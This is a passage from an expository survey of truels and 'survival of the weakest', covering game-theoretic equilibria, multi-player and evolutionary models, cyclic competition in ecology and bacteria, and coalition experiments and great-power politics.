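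The disagreement is about what the players want. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* shows this in a game with two players, who earn a point for each turn they survive and nothing for a kill. Later points are worth less. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone if both always shoot, or if neither ever shoots. The players can also keep the peace by threatening to shoot on every turn after the first attack.

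Play also depends on whether the number of rounds has a known upper limit. Kilgour and Brams show in *Backward Induction is not Robust* that the players shoot from the start if there is a limit, but may all hold their fire throughout if there is none, even when the truel is certain to end at some point. With a limit, players can reason back from the last turn. Someone can shoot then without fear of a reply, so the others have reason to act earlier.

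Ammunition has a similar effect. When players who never miss fire in turn with unlimited bullets, whoever fires first will be the next to die, so nobody wants to begin. *Truel in the Sun* reports this as one of the cases in which more than one player may survive. A player who knows that an opponent has run out of bullets no longer has that reason to hold fire.

### What survives a change of rules

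The table shows the players' chances when their marksmanship is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, only sole survival counts, and ammunition is unlimited. Their strength shares are 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent.

| Rules | A wins | B wins | C wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Fixed order drawn by lot, passing allowed | 33.2% | 18.5% | 48.3% | 0% |
| Order C, B, A, passing allowed | 19.0% | 30.9% | 50.1% | 0% |
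| Order C, B, A, no passing | 11.0% | 51.1% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Simultaneous, A at B, B at C, C at A, no passing | 43.9% | 7.6% | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Simultaneous, A at C, C at B, B at A, no passing | 22.3% | 36.5% | 6.9% | 34.3% |

C does better than its share whenever the players fire one at a time, but it is not always the favourite. If they fire in the order C, B, A and C is not allowed to pass, B becomes the favourite. When the players fire simultaneously at this level of accuracy, C does worse than its share in both equilibria.

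The best shot's disadvantage is more consistent. A wins less than its share in every row, although in one by only half a percentage point. There are exceptions, such as a fixed order with passing allowed in which A is certain to fire before B, where A wins about 47 percent of the time. In *Truel in the Sun*, Bert has 56 percent of the total strength and wins 70 percent of the time, because he never misses and fires before the only other player who would have aimed at him.

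Kilgour and Brams add three findings that they consider robust, quoted in *Truel in the Sun*: pacts between players are fragile, unlimited ammunition may help to keep the peace, and an indefinite number of rounds can deter players from trying to get in the last shot. The last two concern whether shooting starts at all. If it never does, the weakest player survives, but so does everyone else, and the weakest player is no closer to winning.

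## More than three players, and populations of players

When a fourth player, D, joins the contest, a hit leaves a truel instead of a duel. Each player has to know how every possible truel would turn out before choosing a target. Players can work this out by backward induction, solving the duels first, then the truels that lead to them, and finally the four-player contest. When the shooting order is random, the best target is the opponent whose removal leaves the shooter best placed in the truel that follows.

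Four players can form 11 different groups of two or more survivors, and ten players can form 1,013. When players shoot in a fixed order, the solution depends on whose turn it is as well as on who is alive. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias solved the fixed-order version in which players cannot pass, starting with small groups and working up to larger ones. They proved that for any number of players, this game has an equilibrium in which each choice depends only on who is alive and whose turn it is.

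### The weakest of four is somebody's target

Archetti worked through an example in which A, B, C and D have marksmanship 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each row of the table uses the truel formulas to give one shooter's chance of winning after a particular opponent has been eliminated.

| Shooter | If A falls | If B falls | If C falls | If D falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 23.5% | 22.6% | 20.6% |
| B | 21.1% | – | 34.6% | 33.3% |
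| C | 33.3% | 32.0% | – | 46.1% |
| D | 45.6% | 44.5% | 42.8% | – |

A aims at B, B at C, C at D, and D at A. B does not aim at A because, with A gone, B would be the strongest of the three remaining players and both of the others would attack it. C gains most by hitting D, because C then becomes the weakest of three, and nobody attacks the weakest player in a truel.

For players of similar strength, Archetti's rule is to aim at the player just weaker than yourself or, if you are the weakest, at the strongest. He states that the same rule holds with more than four players. Targeting the strongest opponent is a special feature of the truel, where the next hit leaves a duel and the middle player has no reason to fear becoming the strongest.

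Each player's chance of winning is an average over the four possible first hits, weighted by the shooters' accuracy. A loses at once if D makes the first hit, so A's chance is

(1 × 0.2353 + 0.9 × 0.2262 + 0.8 × 0.2058)/3.4 = 0.178.

The same calculation gives 0.213 for B, 0.271 for C and 0.338 for D. Archetti prints 0.176 for A, but his four figures then add up to 0.998 instead of 1. D is still the most likely to win, with about 1.64 times its share of wins, even though C shoots at it. If everyone aimed at their strongest opponent instead, D would win 45 percent of the time and A only 7 percent.

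Under this rule, when n players are almost identical, each is the target of exactly one other, so all are about equally likely to be eliminated first. This remains true until three are left. The weakest player reaches that final truel with probability 3/n and then wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning is 3/(2n). The strongest also reaches it with probability 3/n but wins only one time in six, so its overall chance is 1/(2n). However many players there are, the weakest has one and a half times the 1/n chance it would have if all were equally likely to win, and the strongest has half that chance.

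Archetti compares the rule with fights among red deer. He cites a 1992 analysis that found that stags prefer to fight the animal immediately below them in the hierarchy. This is weak evidence for the model, because stags might have other reasons for this preference. They might avoid much stronger rivals for fear of injury and much weaker ones because there is nothing to gain. A better test would be whether the weakest stags challenge the strongest. Early observers did see weak stags attack strong ones more often than expected by chance, but this may be because strong stags hold the territories that weak ones want, and the very weakest seldom fight at all.

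### A very small fourth player

Archetti gives no figures for a player far weaker than the rest, but his method can be used to calculate them. The calculations here keep A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and vary only D.

If D hits with 3 percent of its shots, all three stronger players aim at someone else. A and B have much more to gain by hitting each other than by hitting D. For C the choice is almost even, since it wins 46.2 percent of the time after hitting A and 46.1 percent after hitting D. Because the others target each other, D wins 3.3 percent of the time, compared with its strength share of 1.1 percent.

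If D hits with 5 percent of its shots, C does slightly better by removing D and becoming the weakest player. D still wins 3.8 percent of the time, compared with a share of 1.8 percent.

| D's marksmanship | Who aims at D | D's strength share | D wins | D's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Nobody | 1.1% | 3.3% | 3.04 |
| 0.035 | Nobody | 1.3% | 3.9% | 3.03 |
| 0.036 | C | 1.3% | 2.8% | 2.13 |
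| 0.05 | C | 1.8% | 3.8% | 2.11 |
| 0.2 | C | 6.9% | 13.1% | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | C | 15.6% | 26.9% | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | C | 20.6% | 33.8% | 1.64 |

C changes its target when D's marksmanship passes about 3.57 percent. A slight improvement past that threshold cuts D's chance of winning by more than a quarter, and D's marksmanship has to reach about 5 percent to make up the loss. B keeps aiming at A until D's marksmanship reaches 10 percent, then switches to C. From that point, all four players follow Archetti's rule.

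D does better than its share on every line of the table, but it becomes the most likely winner only when its accuracy reaches about 53 percent. Below that, C is the most likely winner, except when D's accuracy is between 10 and about 28 percent. In that range A leads, because B has switched its aim from A to C and the only player still aiming at A is a poor shot.

### One small player among many equal rivals

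Suppose that n rivals all have marksmanship a, that one small player has marksmanship d, and that the rivals ignore the small player until only one of them is left. The small player then has to win a single duel, which it does with probability

d/(a + d).

Its strength share is d/(na + d). Dividing the first by the second gives its chance-to-share ratio:

(na + d)/(a + d).

As d becomes very small, this ratio approaches n. With two rivals, it is the ratio already found for C in a truel.

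The ratio rises with n because the small player's share falls while its chance of winning stays about the same. If each rival is a hundred times as accurate as the small player, the small player wins just under 1 percent of the time whether it faces one rival or ten. Its chance does rise if a fixed amount of strength is split among more rivals. A player with 1 percent of the total strength wins 1 percent of the time against a single opponent with the other 99 percent, but 9.2 percent of the time if ten rivals split that 99 percent equally.

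The rivals have good reason to ignore the small player as long as it is weak enough. If one of them hits another rival, the remaining n − 1 share whatever the small player does not win, so each has a chance of a/((a + d)(n − 1)). If it hits the small player instead, the n equal rivals each have a chance of 1/n. Hitting a rival is better whenever

d < a/(n − 1).

The small player is also more likely to win than any one rival if d is greater than a/n, so there is a narrow range in which it is both ignored and the favourite. With ten rivals, that range runs from 10 to about 11 percent of a rival's marksmanship. At 10.5 percent, the small player has about 1 percent of the total strength and wins 9.5 percent of the time, while each rival wins 9.0 percent. In a truel, the weakest player needs at least 19.5 percent of the total strength to be the favourite.

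These results depend on the rivals being equal. If three rivals hit with 100, 99 and 98 percent of their shots and know this, the least accurate of them aims at the small player once the small player's accuracy exceeds about a third of 1 percent. It does so because, with the small player gone, it would be the weakest of three near-equals, and the player in that position wins half the time. The small player's ratio then drops from about 3 to about 2. A small player is therefore safest when its rivals are either exactly matched or far enough apart that none would gain much by becoming the weakest.

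### When the winners multiply

Players who repeatedly face the same kinds of opponent may change the makeup of the population they fight in. Archetti studied this by letting each type of player become more common the more often it wins. Three randomly picked individuals fight each truel, firing in random order.

Imagine a population in which everyone hits with probability x, so that each wins a third of its truels. A newcomer who hits with a lower probability y watches the other two shoot at each other and then wins the duel with probability y/(x + y). This is more than a third whenever y is greater than x/2, so the weaker type spreads. A newcomer who is a better shot draws fire from both residents and wins with probability

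y²/((x + y)(2x + y)),

which is more than a third only if y is greater than 2x.

With three types, these two conditions mean that a population of C can keep out both A and B if neither is more than twice as accurate as C. A population of A is safe only if A is more than twice as accurate as B. Small improvements in marksmanship die out and small losses spread. Archetti calls this a paradox because natural selection normally produces gradual improvement.

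Strong players regain their advantage when enough of the contests are duels instead of truels. With marksmanship of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 for A, B and C, Archetti's conditions imply that a population of A is stable if truels make up less than about 16 percent of all contests, and a population of C is stable if truels make up more than about 32 percent. A population of B is stable between 15 and 18 percent. Between 18 and 32 percent no type is stable, and A, B and C become common in turn, in cycles that can last for thousands of generations.

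Kontorovsky, Pinasco and Vazguez (2021), in *Random Multi-Player Games*, found stable coexistence instead of cycles in a similar model with two types of player, "perfect" ones who never miss and "mediocre" ones who hit half the time. Players fire in a fixed order drawn by lot and may pass. Mediocre players take over if duels make up no more than one seventh of contests, and perfect players take over if duels make up more than two fifths. Between those limits, the population settles into a steady mixture of the two types. For example, if a quarter of the contests are duels, a third of the players are perfect.

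Kontorovsky and colleagues then let players meet only their neighbours in a network and copy the more successful ones. When each player had three neighbours, coexistence was possible only when about 25 to 34 percent of contests were duels, a narrower range than before. Mediocre players could therefore take over at a higher share of duels, and perfect players at a lower share.

Tournaments favour strong players more. Toral and Amengual set up truels among players whose marksmanship was drawn at random. Players who never missed won most often when the firing order was random, but not when it was fixed. The same was true when each winner stayed on to face two new opponents.

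Archetti's populations and these tournaments use the same random-order truel but differ in who meets whom. In three quarters of the tournament truels, the best shooter is more than twice as accurate as the worst, a gap often too wide for the weakest to be the favourite. In Archetti's model, a newcomer faces a population of identical residents and does very well if it is only slightly weaker than they are.

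The pattern of contacts can also reverse the result. In simulated truels on a scale-free network, where a few players have many neighbours and most have few, better shots survived more often. Players aimed at their strongest neighbour but spared anyone of their own type, so the best shots never fired at one another. This removed much of the danger they normally face in a truel.

### Cyclic rivalry

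The phrase "survival of the weakest" also describes a different process, in which three species compete as in rock-paper-scissors, and each can displace one of the others but loses to the third. Frean and Abraham (2001), in *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, found that the least competitive species should have the largest population and be the least likely to die out, so weakening a species can make it more numerous.

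Suppose rock is slow to displace scissors. Scissors then become plentiful and wipe out paper, the only threat to rock. With paper gone, rock eventually displaces all the scissors.

Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008), in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, analysed this with a fixed number of individuals who meet at random. If rock displaces scissors at rate 0.2, scissors displace paper at 0.4, and paper displaces rock at 0.4, the populations balance at 40 percent rock, 40 percent scissors and 20 percent paper. In general, the species that displaces the slowest one is the rarest at this balance point. Random fluctuations carry the populations away from it in widening loops until one reaches zero, and the rarest is closest to zero all along.

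Because of this, the slowest species' chance of winning approaches 100 percent as the population grows, even if its rate is only slightly lower than the others'. Berr and colleagues call this the "law of the weakest". They simulated populations of different sizes, with 10,000 runs for each setting, and found that the slowest species usually won when there were more than about 100 individuals.

Very small populations follow a different rule, the "law of stay-out", under which the species involved in the fewest encounters has the best chance of surviving. With one individual of each species, the first encounter decides which species survives, because the one that took no part then faces only opponents it can beat. In this case, rock and scissors each survive with probability 0.4, and paper with probability 0.2. Berr and colleagues found that the law describes populations of up to about 20.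 Between 20 and 100, the results are mixed.

Frean and Abraham also found that selection within each species favors the most competitive individuals, which makes the species as a whole less common. In Archetti's truels, a weaker individual gains directly from its weakness, whereas in a cycle the whole species benefits, including any stronger members.

### An experiment with bacteria

Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, built such a cycle from three strains of *E. coli*. Each strain released a different toxin and was immune to its own toxin and one other strain's. Red killed Green, Green killed Blue, and Blue killed Red.

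They first tested the strains against each other in pairs. Red eliminated Green in less than five days, Green eliminated Blue by the sixth day, and Blue took seven days to eliminate Red. All three grew at similar speeds, so the difference came from their toxins, and Blue's was the weakest.

When Liao and colleagues mixed equal amounts of all three strains on plates and copied the growth to fresh plates every day, Blue took over at four of the five starting densities. At the fifth, all three were still present after 30 days. Blue also won when a robot placed the colonies in a regular grid.

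Blue could have won because it was the weakest strain or because it killed the strongest. To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped the second immunity genes, which reversed the cycle without changing the strengths of the toxins. Red now killed Blue, Blue killed Green, and Green killed Red. Green should have won if killing the strongest strain had been the advantage, but Blue won again.

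This reversal is the most convincing part of the experiment, although the researchers ran the grid experiments only once at each density. They explored other conditions with a computer model, running 100 simulations for each setting. In the model, the weakest strain always won if the middle toxin was almost as strong as the strongest. If the middle toxin was closer in strength to the weakest, the middle strain was most likely to win, and at some strengths in between, all three strains could survive. The strongest strain never won when the strains started evenly mixed, but it could win if they started in concentric rings with the strongest at the centre, where the middle strain shielded it from Blue.

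*Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* describes an experiment in which geography also mattered. Toxin-producing, resistant and sensitive bacteria competed in a spreading colony. The sensitive strain grew fastest but died out, and the other two shared the edge of the colony in separate sectors. If the resistant strain was the weakest, as Berr and colleagues judged in an earlier experiment with the same three kinds of bacteria, then its enemy, the sensitive strain, disappeared first, as in their model. But the resistant strain did not go on to displace the toxin producer at the edge.

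*Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025) describes the effect in simulations of moving predators that grow hungry and die, including in crowded conditions where few die of natural causes.

### How a cycle differs from a truel

In a truel, A beats both of the others more often than not, and C survives because A and B choose to shoot at each other. The bacteria in a cycle release their toxins without choosing a target, and which strain dies depends on its immunities.

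"Weakest" also means something different in a cycle of species than in a truel. In a truel, C is the underdog against everyone, including its last opponent, so it wins less than half the time. The weakest species in a cycle is only the slowest to destroy its victim, and because that victim is the last opponent it meets, its chance of final victory can approach certainty.

Archetti writes that the weakest type in a truel can take over a population, whereas in Frean and Abraham's model it only avoids disappearing. The results of Berr and colleagues and of Liao and colleagues weaken that contrast, because in both studies the weakest type was the only one left.

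In both a truel and a cycle, the fighting removes the weakest party's most dangerous enemy without harming the weakest. To tell which one a real conflict resembles, we would need to know whether the strongest party could beat each of the others separately. If it could, as in a truel, the weakest is protected only while its rivals choose to target each other.

### Cycles of four

The law of the weakest fails in cycles of more than three species, according to *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model with a randomly switching* (2017), which explains that the weakest of three prevails by helping the species that preys on its predator. For four species, *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) proposes a broader maxim, that the prey of the weakest species' prey is the least likely to survive. In a cycle of three, that species is the weakest one's predator,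 so the maxim gives the law of the weakest. In a cycle of four, it is the species opposite the weakest, and since neither attacks the other, removing it does not make the weakest safe. The maxim also becomes less reliable when the strengths of the two opposite pairs are nearly balanced.

Murdie, Abrams and colleagues (2026) compared cycles of three and four equally strong species in *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities*. When competition is strong, three species dominate in turn, each for longer than the one before. Four species instead settle into one of two stable alliances, each an opposite pair, because the members of each pair do not compete with each other. The starting numbers determine which alliance wins.

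## When the stronger players hold back or combine

C has an advantage because A and B treat each other as the main danger. A and B could instead both hold their fire until C has to start the shooting, or agree to remove C before they fight each other.

### An equilibrium that favours the best shot

In the standard solutions, a player's choice depends only on who is alive and whose turn it is. If players can also remember who aimed at whom, and can choose between actions at random, the same truel may have other equilibria, including some in which C does very badly.

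Suppose A, B and C hit their targets with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and fire in the order B, A, C. Each may pass, but if all three pass in a row, the truel ends and nobody wins. In the usual equilibrium, A and B shoot at each other and C passes. C then wins 81.5 percent of the time, B 16.5 percent and A 2 percent.

In the other equilibrium, B passes first, and then A passes. C now has to fire, because a third pass would leave it with nothing. It aims at B 82 percent of the time and at A 18 percent. If C misses, the next step depends on which player it aimed at.

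- After a shot at A, both A and B pass again, and C has to fire again.
- After a shot at B, B fires at A with probability 0.445. Otherwise B passes, A passes, and C has to fire again.

If B ever fires at A and misses, A shoots B.

A now wins 75.3 percent of the time, B 16.5 percent and C 8.2 percent. C's strength share is about 30 percent, so its chance-to-share ratio falls from 2.75 to 0.28. A wins mostly when C's first shot hits B and A then kills C, which happens with probability 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6 percent.

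### Why nobody departs from it

If A shot B instead of passing, C would have the first shot in the duel, and A would survive only if C missed, which happens 20 percent of the time. Passing gives A a 75.3 percent chance of surviving.

B could open by firing at A. If it hits, which happens with probability 0.9, it faces a duel in which C shoots first and B wins 18.4 percent of the time. If it misses, A kills it. Firing therefore gives B a 16.5 percent chance of winning. Passing helps B only if C then hits A, because B would have the first shot against C and win 91.8 percent of the time. C aims at A just often enough that passing also gives B a 16.5 percent chance of winning.

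C gets nothing by passing. If C aims at A and hits, it faces B with B shooting first and wins 8.2 percent of the time. If it misses, it is back where it started, so aiming at A gives C an 8.2 percent chance of winning. Hitting B is fatal, because A fires next. Aiming at B can help C only if the shot misses, since B may then fire at A and leave C with the first shot at whichever of them survives. B fires at A just often enough that aiming at B also gives C an 8.2 percent chance.

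These choices support one another. If B never fired at A, C would have no reason to aim at B and would always aim at A. A would then do better to end the truce by shooting B at once.

Whenever C aims at B, C hopes to miss. If C could miss on purpose and pass it off as an honest attempt, it would keep doing so until B fired at A, and would win about 81 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. The equilibrium therefore holds only if everyone can see where each shot was aimed and C cannot fake an attempt.

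B wins 16.5 percent of the time in both equilibria, so it gains nothing by holding back, yet its opening move shifts 73 percentage points of winning probability between A and C. B can also open by firing at A with any probability between 0 and 1, which gives a range of equilibria in which A wins from 2 to 75.3 percent of the time. Even a slight advantage to B from shooting or from waiting would determine its choice. A would gladly pay B to wait, but only the sole survivor gets a prize, so A has nothing to offer.

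### When C can be cornered

In this version of the game, C has to act last. If C could pass first, with B and then A to follow, B and A would have to prevent an empty ending instead. If C and B both passed, A would have to shoot and would choose B. Knowing this, B would fire at A. As long as A never misses and B fires directly after C, being able to pass without ending the game guarantees C a chance of winning at least equal to its accuracy, here 80 percent.

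The stronger players can also corner C in the firing order A, B, C if C is accurate enough. C only has to hit more than half the time when the order is B, A, C. A needs only near-perfect aim. With hit probabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for A, B and C, holding back raises A's chance of winning from 8 to 59 percent.

If players can pass without limit, and everyone gets nothing only if the truce never ends, then A and B can force a sufficiently accurate C to shoot by answering each of C's passes with passes of their own. This works whatever the order of fire.

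All this assumes that the players value a truce no more than death. If C valued a truce at more than 8.2 percent of a victory, it could pass and accept the truce.

The counterexample correctly shows that C's advantage does not follow from the rules alone once players can remember earlier play. But it does not show that C is more likely to be cornered, since the usual equilibrium is still possible and B has no reason to prefer one outcome over the other.

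### Agreements that bind

A and B could do much more if they could make binding promises. Bossert and colleagues examined this possibility for players who never miss, whose first priority is to survive and whose second is to have few surviving opponents.

They looked for outcomes in the core, which are those that no player or group can overturn by acting to make all of its members better off. The core has two versions. In the alpha-core, a group can overturn an outcome only if it has a plan that works whatever the outsiders do. In the beta-core, the group may choose its plan after learning what the outsiders will do. This makes outcomes easier to overturn, so the beta-core contains fewer of them.

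When the players fire simultaneously, the outcome in which everyone holds fire and survives is in both cores. Two players who plan to shoot the third cannot be sure of surviving, because the third may shoot one of them at the same moment. When the players fire in turn, the first can shoot the third before the third has a turn, while the second passes. Both survivors prefer this result to a truce among three. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if the intended victim can still shoot back.

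In a simultaneous truel, C, the player whom both opponents would rather face, can be the sole survivor. This outcome is in the alpha-core but not in the beta-core, because the other two can prevent it if they combine and know in advance what C will do. If they know that C will fire into the air, one of them can shoot C and both can live. If they know which of them C will shoot, they can arrange for all three to die, which both prefer to C's victory.

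Restraint is stable in this sense only if someone enforces the agreement. In a single round where all players choose simultaneously whether to shoot, each is tempted to break it, because a player who shoots while the others hold fire survives with one opponent instead of two.

Breaking the truce is less attractive when more rounds remain, because the player who shoots then has to face the remaining opponent in a duel that neither survives. But the temptation to shoot returns in the last round, and without enforcement nobody can count on everyone surviving to the end. Bossert and colleagues still regard three survivors as a plausible result when players can talk to one another, since a lone defector in an early round gains little.

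### Who joins whom

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory to predict which two members of a group of three will combine against the third. He concluded that "the triadic situation often favors the weak over the strong" (quoted in MacKay, 2018, *When Lanchester met Richardson*).

Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, sets out Caplow's assumptions. A stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to. Controlling two others is better than controlling one, which is better than controlling none. Allies' strengths add up. If a strong member tries to force a weaker one into a bad alliance, the weaker one will join the third member instead.

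Shenoy turned this into mathematics by counting how many others each member controls. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. If A and B combine, A controls both others and B controls only C. If B and C combine, B controls both others and C controls only A. B therefore prefers C to A as an ally. A would control both others with either ally, and C would control one, so neither has a preference. An alliance between A and B will not last, since B would leave it for C, but the other two pairs are possible.

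The table gives Caplow's predictions for all eight patterns of strength. It also shows how often they came true in an experiment that W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff published in 1957, before Caplow added the last two patterns.

| Strengths | Predicted alliance | Games out of 90 that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Any two | 80 |
| 3, 2, 2 | The two weaker players | 64 |
| 2, 2, 1 | The weakest with either of the others | 64 |
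| 3, 1, 1 | None | 62 |
| 4, 3, 2 | The weakest with either of the others | 79 |
| 4, 2, 1 | None | 60 |
| 3, 2, 1 | The strongest with either of the others | Not tested |
| 2, 1, 1 | The strongest with either of the others | Not tested |

Being weak no longer makes a member attractive as an ally when one member, A, is at least as strong as the other two, B and C, combined. If A is stronger than B and C together, as with strengths of 3, 1, 1 or 4, 2, 1, it needs no ally and they cannot threaten it. If B and C together exactly equal A, as with 3, 2, 1 or 2, 1, 1, they can block A but not control it, so each would rather join A.

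### The experiment with the board game

*Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation* (Preston, 1964) describes an experiment in which thirty groups of three men raced counters along a path of 67 spaces. At each throw of a die, every player moved the number thrown multiplied by his strength, so the strongest would always win if everyone played alone. At any time, two players could combine and move a joint counter with their strengths added together. They had to agree on how to divide the prize of 100 points and could not break the alliance afterwards. Each group played three games with each of six patterns of strength.

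In *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions*, Shelly reports that, with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players combined in 59 of the 90 games, the strongest and the weakest in 20, and the two strongest in 9. In the other two games, nobody combined and the strongest player won alone. The weakest player was thus on the winning side in 79 games, the middle player in 68, and the strongest in 31.

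Preston notes that the stronger partner on the winning side usually got the larger part of the prize, and that the weakest players made the most offers. The weakest players won more often than the others but received less when they did.

Caplow's theory does not explain why B and C combined so much more often than A and C. Shelly describes a refinement by Jerome Chertkoff, who considered whom each player would approach. B would approach only C, while A and C are each equally likely to approach either of the others. An alliance forms only when two players choose each other, which happens half the time for B and C, a quarter of the time for A and C, and never for A and B. B and C should therefore combine twice as often as A and C. In Vinacke and Arkoff's games they did so about three times as often, though Chertkoff found that the prediction fit well when he used only the first game of each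 series.

The players also formed alliances in about a third of the games in which one of them could beat the other two combined. The strongest player was already certain to win and had no reason to form an alliance, and the two weaker players would still lose if they combined. Shelly suggests that players who had found alliances useful under the other patterns had come to value them for their own sake.

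### Was the strongest player really strong?

In 1960 Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood objected that the players with strengths of 4, 3 and 2 were equally powerful, and that they had mistaken the numbers on their counters for real differences in power. Any two could beat the third, and nobody could count on winning without an ally. If everyone understood this, all three alliances would be equally common and allies would split the prize evenly.

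Kelley and Arrowood had groups play 20 games with this one pattern. Preston reports that the three alliances formed in more nearly equal numbers in the later games. Shelly adds that when Kelley and Arrowood gave players real power to match their apparent strength, the preference for weaker allies appeared and grew with practice.

The objection is a good one against the original board game, but later evidence did not settle it. In a 1966 experiment, Vinacke and three colleagues explained the true situation to players, but the players did not generally shift towards equal numbers of alliances. Only those who understood the explanation best did. Sheldon Stryker and George Psathas ran another experiment in which two players had a strength of 6 and the third had 1, 3 or 5. The weak player joined alliances equally often at all three strengths, as Kelley and Arrowood's reasoning implies, although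 Stryker and Psathas made the players form an alliance in every game.

In Shelly's own experiment, players were in separate rooms and proposed alliances by pulling switches. Forty groups each played one game with strengths of 4, 3 and 2. If nobody combined within ten moves, the strongest player took the whole prize. In half the groups, allies divided the prize in proportion to their strengths, and the two weaker players combined in 14 of 20 games. In the other half, allies had to split it equally, and the two weaker players still combined in 11 of 20. The samples are small, but a weak ally seems to be attractive for more than the smaller share it would take. The strongest player was also the most likely to propose nothing, as one would expect, since that player won by default.

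A weak player's appeal as an ally also depends on the alliance being sure to win. Chertkoff ran a mock political convention in which an alliance could win the nomination and still lose the election. When a stronger candidate had a better chance of winning the election, the other players preferred to ally with the strongest player.

Communication may help weak players in larger groups. *Coalitions and Group Decision Making* describes an experiment with groups of five students in which social pressure and the weak players' ability to talk to one another reduced the strongest players' winnings.

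Preston thought the ban on breaking alliances was the least realistic part of the original game. Once an alliance has put two players ahead, one of them may no longer need the other. In his experiment, 40 groups each played 30 games with strengths of 4, 3 and 2. Allies could separate at any time and did so in many games, though most alliances lasted.

Players also at first preferred the stronger of their two opponents as an ally. Those told to compete kept that preference, while those told to cooperate gradually came to prefer weaker allies. Players who joined the weaker opponent scored higher, but neither group learned this to a significant degree. The weakest player's popularity in Vinacke and Arkoff's games may therefore have depended on rules that prevented anyone from deserting that player.

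### Three powers

Scholars of international relations have argued about the same choice among states. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, summarises the disagreement over systems with three great powers.

Some scholars consider three-power systems safe. If the powers are about equal and one attacks another, the third helps the victim, because an attacker that absorbed its victim would be too strong for the third to resist. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that no great power would be eliminated under these conditions. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose added in 1989 that three powers are more stable than two, because with two there is no third power to correct an imbalance.

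Randall Schweller drew the opposite conclusion in 1998, because the third power can also join the attack. If two of three equal powers combine, the victim has no possible ally left, so any cooperation between two of them threatens the existence of the other. Both arguments depend on what the third power does, which equal strength alone does not determine.

The incentives are clearer when the players have unequal power. In Motin's example, A, B and C have 9, 6 and 3 points of power. Allies divide what they take from the loser, and the stronger ally gets more.

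| Alliance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B defeat C | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| A and C defeat B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| B and C defeat A | 0 | 12 | 6 |

A would rather join C, but B and C each do best by joining the other. C doubles its power, though its partner is still twice its size.

These strengths are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, for which Caplow predicted that A would be in every alliance. The two predictions differ because Motin's B and C defeat A, whereas Caplow assumed that two allies whose combined strength equals their opponent's can only hold it off, so B and C would gain nothing to divide.

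Motin examined the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and China in the third and sixth centuries AD, and concluded that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. This is modest support, because clear cases are rare and depend on which states count as great powers. Schweller had treated Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as a system of three from 1936, but Motin rejects that case because he also counts France as a great power.

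Motin also argues that when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to seize what it has. This limits any protection a weak power gets from its rivals' hostility to each other. Each rival may want it to survive as a counterweight, but neither can let the other take all of it.

### Alliances that outlast their victory

C's best ally is B. In a random-order truel, both already aim at A, so they act like allies without having to promise anything. But C cannot rely on B's behaviour after A is eliminated.

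How much this matters depends on C's chances against B alone. Suppose the stronger side always wins, and A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. If B and C eliminate A, B can then eliminate C. The weaker partner in any other pair faces the same danger. A player who foresees this will refuse to be the weaker partner, so no alliance forms and all three survive, though C wins nothing.

Partners of equal strength do not have this problem, because neither can overpower the other. With strengths of 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker players can safely remove the strongest. With 2, 2 and 1, the two stronger players can safely combine and destroy the weakest. In Caplow's theory, the weakest is the most sought-after ally in that case, and Vinacke and Arkoff's players behaved accordingly. But they were dividing points, so they had no reason to fear their partners after the game.

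In a truel, C can be less cautious, because the worse shot in a duel still wins sometimes. If A, B and C hit their targets with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and fire in random order, C's chance of winning still rises when A is shot.

The alliance that hurts C is the one between A and B. If both aim at C until it is eliminated, and C aims at A, C's chance of winning drops from 37 percent to 8.9 percent. A's rises from 29.6 to 44.4 percent and B's from 33.3 to 46.7 percent. Even so, A and B are each still tempted to shoot the other first.

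Whether A and B can resist betraying each other depends on how often they miss. Suppose that everyone can see where each shot is aimed, and that once A or B does anything other than fire at C, both go back to shooting at each other for good. At these levels of accuracy, the threat of renewed fighting is too weak to keep B to the agreement. B wins 49.3 percent of the time if it shoots at A and 44.4 percent if it fires at C as agreed, because a shot at A has a 60 percent chance of removing the only player who could punish the betrayal.

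If everyone's accuracy is halved, a betrayal will probably miss and leave the traitor facing a hostile rival. B's chance of winning is then 41.3 percent if it betrays A and 45.5 percent if it keeps the agreement. A's chance is 44.4 percent if it betrays B and 49.5 percent if it keeps the agreement. The pact therefore holds without enforcement, and C still wins only 8.9 percent of the time.

If the players' accuracies are in these proportions, the pact can hold as long as B hits less than about 44 percent of the time. C is therefore safest from such a pact when each rival can destroy the other with a single blow, or when neither can tell whom the other aimed at.

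## When fighting costs the fighters

In an ordinary truel, a player who eliminates one opponent enters the duel with the other as strong as before. In most real fights, both sides lose something. This can help the weakest player by wearing down its rivals, or hurt it by making it a safer target than they are.

### Targets that shoot back

Archetti changed the random-order truel so that the target returns fire at once with its usual accuracy, and either or both players may be killed. If each player still attacks its strongest opponent, those with marksmanship 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 win with probabilities 0.190, 0.196 and 0.399. Nobody survives in the other 21.5 percent of truels.

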